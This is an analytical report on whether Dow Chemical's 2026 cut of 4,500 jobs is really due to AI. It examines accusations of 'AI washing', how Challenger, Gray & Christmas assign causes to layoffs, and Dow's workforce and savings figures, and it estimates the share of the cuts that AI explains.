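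Peter Dmytro Geleta, a former DuPont executive, doubted that AI would eliminate operators or many engineers. He said Tesla could collect millions of hours of driving data, but nobody can put a polyethylene plant through every possible upset to teach a computer how to respond. He did not expect plants to run themselves within five or ten years. Dow's Debra Bauler said something similar in March. Most of the savings Dow's executives described were in offices, purchasing and maintenance.

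Geleta also called AI a convenient excuse for over-hiring and other poor decisions. Over-hiring plausibly explains layoffs at technology companies that grew rapidly during the pandemic, but it doesn't fit Dow very well. Dow had about 1,900 fewer employees at the end of 2025 than at the end of 2019.

Govind Khalsa, who works for a workflow software company and advises a chemical company, thought AI could let fewer people handle marketing, product management or the supply chain. His employer could benefit if manufacturers believed this. But he also described Dow's programme as a "classic reset of the cost base" that chemical companies go through every few years. "AI or no AI, it usually happens," he said. Both views can be true, because a company short of money also has a reason to automate.

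Fan Li, a consultant on AI and research who spent more than a decade at DuPont, defended Dow. He was struck by "how openly Dow frames this move around AI and automation" and called it a bold choice when most companies avoid making the connection. But Dow was less open than Li suggested, because it had not connected AI to particular job losses.

Other coverage mixed criticism of Dow with criticism of companies in general. International Business Times UK's *Dow Chemical's 'Transform to Outperform' Plan Eliminates 4,500 Jobs* asked whether AI was really driving the cuts, then quoted Forrester's report and Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, who had called AI a "very investor-friendly message". Neither quotation was about Dow, but a reader could easily think that Forrester and Kinder had examined its plans.

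### Did Dow have a reason to exaggerate?

The supposed motive for AI washing is that investors would rather hear about technology than weak demand. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surge in January; Highest January Total Since 2009* (2026), Andy Challenger, whose firm helps dismissed employees find new work, said of AI that "the market appears to be rewarding companies that mention it".

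In a December 2025 Resume.org poll of 1,000 US hiring managers, 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs because it was received better than admitting to financial constraints, according to People Managing People. Only 9% said AI had fully replaced roles. This was a commercial poll, and hiring managers don't usually write the announcements of companies as large as Dow. It is better evidence that employers are tempted to overstate AI's role in layoffs than that any particular employer has done so.

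Dow published its losses and weak sales forecast the same morning as the job cuts, so it could not have used AI to hide its troubles. It might still have hoped that citing AI would make the bad news sound better, and a company with poor results has more reason to want that.

Fitterling's behaviour on the January call is some evidence against the idea that Dow was strongly motivated to impress investors with AI. Frank Mitsch's question about AI gave him an ideal opportunity to do so, but he began his answer with "it's not all AI".

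Companies also have reasons not to link layoffs to AI. Andy Challenger told CFO Dive in 2025 that some avoid doing so because they "don't want press on it". Dow's cuts received a good deal of press coverage, much of it unfavorable.

Cappelli said companies used to announce "phantom layoffs" to raise their share price and never carry them out, but stopped when investors noticed. Dow had completed more than half of its cuts by July, so they are not phantom layoffs.

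### What surveys and employment studies can tell us

About four in ten employers expected to reduce their workforce where AI could automate tasks, according to a World Economic Forum survey from January 2025. Dow's similar expectation is therefore not unusual, but the survey result doesn't show how many jobs each employer expected to cut.

The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026) cites a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in which executives in the United States and Europe expected AI to reduce headcount by only 0.7% over three years. Dow is cutting 13% of its workforce in about the same time. Either Dow expected far more from AI than the average company, or most of its cuts had other causes. The second seems much more likely, but an average can include many companies that expect no change and a few that expect a large one.

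S&P Global concluded from its business surveys that AI alone could not explain recent headcount reductions, and that other factors were often at least as important. Respondents expected AI investment to reduce employment only slightly over the following year.

The Irish Times reported on research that found little difference in wages, job growth or hiring between jobs that AI could plausibly do and jobs it couldn't. Other studies suggest that large companies adopting AI have made relatively more layoffs and that people early in their careers are worse affected, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report. Dow has not published the occupations and ages of the people losing their jobs, which would be needed to apply these findings to its cuts.

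Dow's cuts are also too small to noticeably affect the national figures. Between 1.5 and 1.8 million Americans lose their jobs in an ordinary month, according to Oxford Economics. Even if all 4,500 workers Dow is cutting lived in the United States and were replaced by AI, they would make up at most 0.3% of one month's total.

### How layoff counts assign a cause

Most claims about how many jobs AI has eliminated rely on a count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Its researchers read public statements and government filings and record the reason the employer gives for each cut. They do not investigate whether that reason is true, so the count is not an independent measure of what caused the cuts, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) pointed out.

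The AI category includes cuts by companies that are moving money and people towards AI projects, as well as those replacing workers with software, according to IT Brew's *AI the job cut decider this month* (2026). If a company dismisses 100 salespeople to pay for a data centre, their jobs can count as AI cuts even if AI doesn't take over their work.

The AI category can also miss cases. In the first half of 2025 the firm recorded only 75 cuts under AI but 20,000 under "technological update", and Andy Challenger suspected that some of the latter were AI cuts. By the end of the year the AI figure had reached 54,836. AI improved too little in those months to explain such a jump, so employers had probably become much more willing to cite it. Counting all the "technological update" cuts as AI cuts would raise AI's share of 2025 job cuts from 4.5% to 6.2%, according to Econbrowser's *Announced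 Job Layoffs Attributed to AI* (2026).

The firm has not said publicly which reason it recorded for Dow, but its January figures narrow the possibilities. It counted 4,701 cuts at chemical companies, mainly from Dow, which it described as having "cited a shift to implementing artificial intelligence and automation". The totals for the different reasons add up exactly to the total for all cuts, so each job has only one reason. Only five reasons had totals large enough to include all of Dow's cuts:

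| Reason | Jobs, January 2026 | Could it include Dow's 4,500? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract loss | 30,784 | No, if it includes the 30,000 at UPS, which was ending its work for Amazon |
| Market and economic conditions | 28,392 | Yes |
| Restructuring | 20,044 | Not if it also includes Amazon's 16,000 |
| Closing of stores, units or plants | 12,738 | Yes, but it would be an odd choice |
| Artificial intelligence | 7,624 | Yes |

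The firm most likely attributed Dow's cuts to AI, given its description of the company. If so, Dow made up 59% of the AI cuts in January, and without it the AI share of all cuts that month would have been about 3% instead of 7%. The firm could have split Dow's cuts between two reasons, but nothing in its report suggests that it did.

The chemical total also suggests that the firm counted Dow's cuts worldwide, so a job cut at Terneuzen could appear in what journalists describe as a count of US layoffs.

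One large announcement can easily change the monthly count of cuts blamed on AI. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, which was 28% of that month's total and more than 16 times as many as in October. In the year to November, they blamed it for 142,393 cuts, or 21% of all those announced. Dow's 4,500 would be about 3% of the cuts blamed on AI in that period.

Public trackers tend to be less strict. Duarte (2025), in *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs*, includes layoffs where a company or a major news report directly named AI or automation as a driver. He counts Amazon's 16,000 January cuts, which exceed Challenger, Gray & Christmas's AI total for that month. Andy Challenger thought Amazon's cuts had more to do with over-hiring and management layers. Duarte also lists 1,700 cuts at the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, although his evidence is that the AI boom had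 brought the company record orders.

Duarte's entries give the number of employees affected, with no adjustment for how much AI contributed to the cuts. A company that named AI as one of several reasons is counted the same way as one that named only AI. On a list like this, either all 4,500 of Dow's job cuts would count as AI layoffs or none would.

Eurofound mostly avoids this problem because it classifies events by type, such as internal restructuring or closure. However, its worldwide entry for Dow gives only a range, 3,700 to 4,500 jobs, apparently because it treats about 800 cuts from the year before as possibly part of the total.

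### What kind of claim did Dow make?

Dow said that AI would contribute to its earnings target, talked openly about the downturn, and had described some of its AI systems well before it announced the cuts. It did not say anything like "AI has replaced 4,500 of our employees", which would have been false according to Bauler's account in March. The home-services company Angi made a much stronger claim than Dow in January, when it said it was cutting 350 jobs "in light of AI-driven efficiency improvements".

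Dow's claim was vague, however, because no result could prove "in part" wrong. International Business Times UK quoted the company as planning to use AI and automation in areas like maintenance, production and fulfilment, which cover much of what a chemical company does. By contrast, Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). That is also only a plan, but one can check later whether the company carried it out and what the remaining employees do.

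Dow has published estimates for other parts of its programme, including more than $400 million from reviewing its sites. It may be unable to do the same for AI, which is combined with other changes to its processes. If so, it had little basis for giving AI such a prominent place in the announcement.

Journalists made the strongest claims, and some linked AI directly to the layoffs. If Challenger, Gray & Christmas then counted all 4,500 job cuts under AI, its tally omitted even the qualifier "in part".

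Dow is therefore a poor example of AI washing, if the term means inventing a technological excuse for job cuts. The fairer criticism is that Dow gave AI more prominence than its evidence justified and did not make clear how much AI contributed to the cuts.

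## How many of the 4,500 jobs can AI plausibly explain?

AI alone probably explains about 500 of the 4,500 job cuts, and perhaps fewer given how early Dow made many of them. Adding ordinary automation might bring the number to about 700. These are rough estimates based on several guesses, not findings by Dow or researchers, and the true number for AI could be below 100 or close to 1,900. There may be no single correct number, because Dow might have kept some of the jobs either with more money or without AI.

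### Why the causes don't add up

Suppose a company employs 100 clerks. If profits are good, it keeps all of them, with or without AI. If profits fall, it dismisses 10 if it has no AI and 15 if it does.

The company cut 15 jobs. It would have cut none without the fall in profits and only ten without AI, so the fall in profits accounts for all 15 and AI accounts for five. These figures add up to 20 because five of the cuts needed both causes and are counted under each.

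Dow may well be in a similar position. Its losses gave it a reason to cut jobs, and AI may have allowed it to cut more than it otherwise could have. AI can also make a cut easier without making it larger. If the company in the example would have dismissed 10 clerks anyway, AI might spare the other 90 from working late. AI would have been very useful but would not explain any of the 10 dismissals.

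### Three ways to count

By the strictest measure, which counts only jobs whose work AI was already doing in January 2026, AI probably explains few of the 4,500 cuts. The best-documented case is the system that checks Dow's freight invoices. Dow receives more than 100,000 of these as PDFs each year. If a clerk needed 15 minutes for each invoice, checking 100,000 would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 full-time jobs at 1,800 hours a year. At 30 minutes each, it would be about 28 jobs.

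Copilot, the Microsoft assistant that nearly 60% of Dow's workforce could use by 2025, might explain some further cuts. If it saved each of those people one hour in a 40-hour week, Dow would gain the equivalent of about 520 full-time employees. But those hours would be scattered across more than 20,000 jobs, so Dow would have to reorganise the work before it could cut many of them. On this measure, AI might explain between a couple of dozen and about 500 of the job cuts, and the public evidence fits the lower end better.

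A second measure counts the jobs that Dow could cut by the end of 2028 only because of AI, or because of AI and ordinary automation together. This counterfactual measure is usually what people mean when they ask how many jobs AI has eliminated. It can include jobs that AI never takes over, such as a manager's job if Dow uses AI to find that the manager's approvals are unnecessary. The estimate of about 500 jobs uses this measure.

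The loosest measure counts every job cut in any process where Dow uses AI. Carter wanted automation and AI to streamline all of Dow's processes, so this measure could cover nearly all 4,500 jobs. But it would include those jobs even if Dow would have cut them all without AI.

### What Dow's employees do

Dow has not published the occupations of the people losing their jobs, but it does publish figures for its workforce. Large employers in the United States have to report how many people they employ in each of several standard job categories. Dow's *Employer Information Report (EEO-1 Component 1)* covers 17,439 people in December 2024, about half of the company's employees:

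| Job category | US employees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Executives and managers | 1,813 | 10.4% |
| Professionals | 6,073 | 34.8% |
| Technicians | 4,185 | 24.0% |
| Sales workers | 249 | 1.4% |
| Administrative support workers | 836 | 4.8% |
| Operatives | 3,615 | 20.7% |
| Craft workers | 636 | 3.6% |
| Labourers and service workers | 32 | 0.2% |

If administrative support workers make up the same share of Dow's workforce worldwide as in the United States, the company has about 1,650 of them. Cutting all their jobs would still leave Dow more than 2,800 short of its 4,500-job target. The share may be higher outside the United States, since companies often put their service centres in cheaper countries, but most of the cuts would still have to come from other jobs.

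The largest group is professionals, who range from accountants and programmers to chemists and plant engineers. Researchers call a job "exposed" to AI if AI could do, or greatly speed up, a large share of its tasks. Accountants and programmers are highly exposed. AI could also do or speed up a plant engineer's calculations, but a person still has to inspect the equipment on site. The category does not show how many people Dow employs in each of these jobs.

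Dow also has relatively few managers. According to its *2025 INtersections Progress Report*, a yearly account of its environmental and social performance, 2,971 of its 34,470 permanent employees were executives, senior leaders or other managers at the end of 2025. If everyone except the chief executive has one boss, these managers supervise an average of 11 to 12 people each. The real average would be lower if Dow classes some supervisors as non-management, which it may do.

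This limits how many jobs Dow can cut by removing layers of management. Cutting between a tenth and a quarter of its managers would eliminate about 300 to 740 jobs. In April, Carter reported a 20% reduction in senior leaders, which would be fewer than 50 people if she meant the 236 whom Dow classes as executives or senior leaders. By July, Dow counted about 2,500 of the job cuts as complete. That is nearly as many people as all its managers, so most of those affected cannot have been managers.

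### Checking the cuts against the savings target

Dow wants about $1.33 billion from productivity. The site reviews should supply more than $400 million of that, which leaves about $930 million for everything else.

Dow spent $5.66 billion on wages and benefits in 2025, or about $164,000 for each permanent employee. At that average, cutting 4,500 jobs would save about $740 million a year.

Dow's July forecast supports this figure. The company expected the job cuts to save more than $200 million in the second half of 2026. If this came entirely from the 2,500 or so roles it already counted as complete, each would save about $160,000 a year. The close match is partly luck, because some people in those roles were probably still at work and Dow would cut other jobs before the end of the year.

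The people losing their jobs may also earn more or less than the average. The first and last rows of this table assume that they cost Dow 25% less or 25% more:

| Yearly cost per role | Saving from 4,500 roles | Left to find from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| $125,000 | $560 million | $370 million |
| $164,000 | $740 million | $190 million |
| $205,000 | $920 million | $10 million |

In the middle case, the job cuts account for a little over half of the productivity gains. Dow could get the remaining $190 million by using fewer contractors. It recorded 58.1 million contractor hours in 2025, 8.1 million fewer than in 2024. A further reduction half that size would save about $200 million, assuming an hour costs Dow $50.

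These figures may count some savings twice. If some of the 4,500 people work at the sites under review, their pay could also be part of the $400 million. For example, if $100 million of the site savings came from those jobs, Dow would have to find $100 million elsewhere. The reviews also cover spending on outside firms, so the site savings may overlap with the savings on contractors.

Dow could therefore reach its productivity target through job cuts, better-run sites and fewer contractors, even if AI saved it no money in other ways. But this doesn't show whether AI made the job cuts possible, because Dow saves the same salary whether AI does a dismissed clerk's work, her colleagues do it, or nobody does.

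At savings of $740 million a year, the job cuts would also recoup Dow's $600–800 million in severance in about 10 to 13 months, with or without AI.

### Comparing the cuts with earlier programmes

Another approach is to compare the number of job cuts per dollar of planned savings with Dow's earlier programmes. Dow planned to cut about 2,000 roles as part of a $1 billion programme in 2023, and about 1,500 as part of another $1 billion programme announced in January 2025. At those rates, a $1.33 billion programme would cut about 2,000 to 2,700 jobs. Dow is cutting 4,500, about 1,800 to 2,500 more.

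AI could explain some of this excess, but so could ordinary automation, fewer management layers and a greater willingness to cut deeply. Subtracting 300 to 740 management jobs leaves roughly 1,100 to 2,200. If the earlier programmes are a fair guide, AI could explain at most about that many, and only if ordinary automation and deeper cuts contributed nothing.

The savings totals for 2023 and 2025 may not be a fair guide, however, because temporary measures made up about half of the 2023 savings, and most of the 2025 savings were to come from outside services and contractors. Excluding those savings, Dow planned to cut 2,000 jobs alongside $500 million of savings in 2023, and 1,500 jobs alongside $300–500 million in 2025. At these rates, a $1.33 billion programme would involve between 4,000 and 6,700 job cuts, so 4,500 would not be unusual.

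That version probably overcorrects, because the 2026 programme also includes large savings that don't come from Dow's payroll. Still, a reasonable change to which savings count as comparable can eliminate the whole excess. Using the 2020 round as the comparison would also eliminate it, since Dow planned then to cut more than 2,000 roles to save only about $300 million.

In 2025, Dow hired 1,484 people, while 1,286 left voluntarily and 1,632 left involuntarily. With a few other changes, its permanent workforce shrank by 1,474. At that rate, Dow would have about 4,400 fewer employees after three more years, at the end of 2028, which is close to the 4,500 job cuts it announced.

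Dow's 2025 job cuts are fairly good evidence that it could have made a cut of this size without AI, because it did not mention AI when it announced them. But companies usually cut the least necessary jobs first, so each round is harder than the last. Dow might have managed one year like 2025 without AI but not four in a row. It was also using some AI in 2025, and it is now cutting faster than an even pace over three years would require.

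### Estimating from the work itself

The most direct way to estimate AI's share is to multiply the 4,500 jobs by three fractions. The first is the share of the cuts that fall on office functions. The second is the share of the work in those jobs that Dow could hand to AI by the end of 2028. The third is the share of the affected jobs that Dow would have kept without AI.

In the middle case, 65% of the cuts, or 2,925 jobs, are in offices. AI takes over 35% of the work in those jobs, equivalent to 1,024 jobs. Dow would have cut half of those 1,024 anyway, so AI explains about 510.

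| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cuts in office functions | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Share of their work AI could take over | 15% | 35% | 70% |
| Share AI and ordinary automation could take over | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Share of those jobs Dow would otherwise have kept | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| **Jobs explained by AI alone** | **80** | **510** | **1,890** |
| **Jobs explained by AI and ordinary automation** | **140** | **730** | **2,160** |

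All of the percentages are assumptions, though there is some evidence for the first. About 51% of Dow's American employees are managers, professionals, sales workers or administrative support workers. Some of the professionals work in laboratories and plants, so the share who work in offices is lower. But Dow's executives mostly talked about streamlining office processes, so office jobs may make up a larger share of the cuts than of the workforce.

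The share of work that AI could take over is the most uncertain estimate. AI is improving so quickly that it may be technically able to do nearly all office work by 2028, but Dow may take longer to put it to use. If an order passes through three old computer systems, an AI agent needs access to all of them, and somebody has to decide what it may approve without asking. The middle figure of 35% assumes that such problems slow Dow down a great deal. The high figure of 70% assumes that AI helps to solve them, for example by rewriting the old programs.

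The comparison with 2023 and 2025 gives some guidance on the share of jobs that Dow would have kept without AI. The excess of 1,800 to 2,500 jobs is 41% to 56% of the total, so the middle case uses 50%. The low case uses 25% because there is evidence that Dow might have cut nearly as many jobs without AI. The high case uses 75% because Dow may already have cut most of the jobs it could easily do without.

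It is unlikely that all three fractions are low or all three are high, so the extremes are less plausible than they look in the table. Changing one fraction at a time, and leaving the other two at their middle values, shows how much each matters:

| Fraction changed | Jobs explained by AI alone |
|---|---|
| Share of work AI could take over | 220 to 1,020 |
| Share of jobs Dow would otherwise have kept | 260 to 770 |
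| Share of cuts in office functions | 390 to 630 |

The result therefore depends most on how much work Dow can hand over to AI. An exact list of the jobs being cut would help less, unless it also showed who or what now does the work.

Ordinary automation explains only about another 220 of the job cuts in the middle case, because Dow has had decades to install ordinary software and AI can do much of the work that such software could still take over. The line between AI and ordinary automation is also somewhat arbitrary. If AI reads a scanned order and an ordinary program then books the delivery, Dow may need both to cut the job, just as a cut may depend on both AI and low profits.

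The calculation also assumes that the office jobs Dow is cutting are no easier for AI to do than other office jobs. If Dow chose those jobs because AI could do them, the share of work should be higher. The calculation further assumes that AI explains no job cuts in the plants. This probably makes little difference, since Dow has mostly described using AI there to increase output and reduce maintenance costs. But AI could allow Dow to employ somewhat fewer engineers and operators by 2028.

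Two forecasts for the wider economy give a rough check. The American and European executives in the National Bureau of Economic Research paper expected AI to reduce headcount by 0.7% over three years, which would be about 240 jobs at a company of Dow's size. Forrester forecast that AI and automation would eliminate 6% of American jobs by 2030. That would be about 2,100 jobs at Dow, or about 1,250 by the end of 2028 if the losses were spread evenly over five years.

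The middle estimates of 510 and 730 lie between these forecasts, which is mildly reassuring. But the forecasts are averages for all kinds of employers, including restaurants and hospitals. They may also be too low, because people have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

### Does the timing rule AI out?

Dow's board approved the severance spending in January 2026, but in April the company was still "redesigning work", according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. Dow therefore can't have arrived at 4,500 by counting jobs its new processes had already made unnecessary.

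Dow also moved quickly, and counted 55% of the cuts as complete by July. If AI explains none of those cuts, and the same share of the remaining 45% as in the calculation above, the middle estimate falls from 510 jobs to 230 and the high estimate from 1,890 to 850.

Companies often cut jobs in anticipation of new technology. A supermarket might stop replacing cashiers because of self-service tills that won't arrive for another six months. Dow's board may likewise have approved 4,500 job cuts partly because it expected AI to take over some of the work later.

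It is fair to attribute those cuts to AI if it takes over the work in time, but otherwise only to the expectation that it would.

Dow also has less time to replace workers with AI than the 2028 target suggests. It planned to pay all of the programme's cash costs in 2026 and 2027. Severance is the largest of these costs, so nearly everyone losing a job should have left by about the end of 2027. That gives Dow less than two years from the announcement to get AI working well enough to replace them.

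If Dow had mainly been waiting for AI to take over work, it could have cut jobs more gradually. At the 2025 rate, nearly 3,900 employees would leave voluntarily over three years. As AI took over enough work, Dow could have left posts empty without paying severance. Some employees would have left jobs that Dow still needed to fill, but it could have moved others into those jobs.

Dow chose to pay severance and made more than half of the cuts in about six months, as one would expect from a company that wanted lower costs soon. This makes the lower half of the range more likely for the 2026 cuts. AI could explain a larger share of the 2027 cuts, because Dow will have had another year to redesign the work and the AI will be better.
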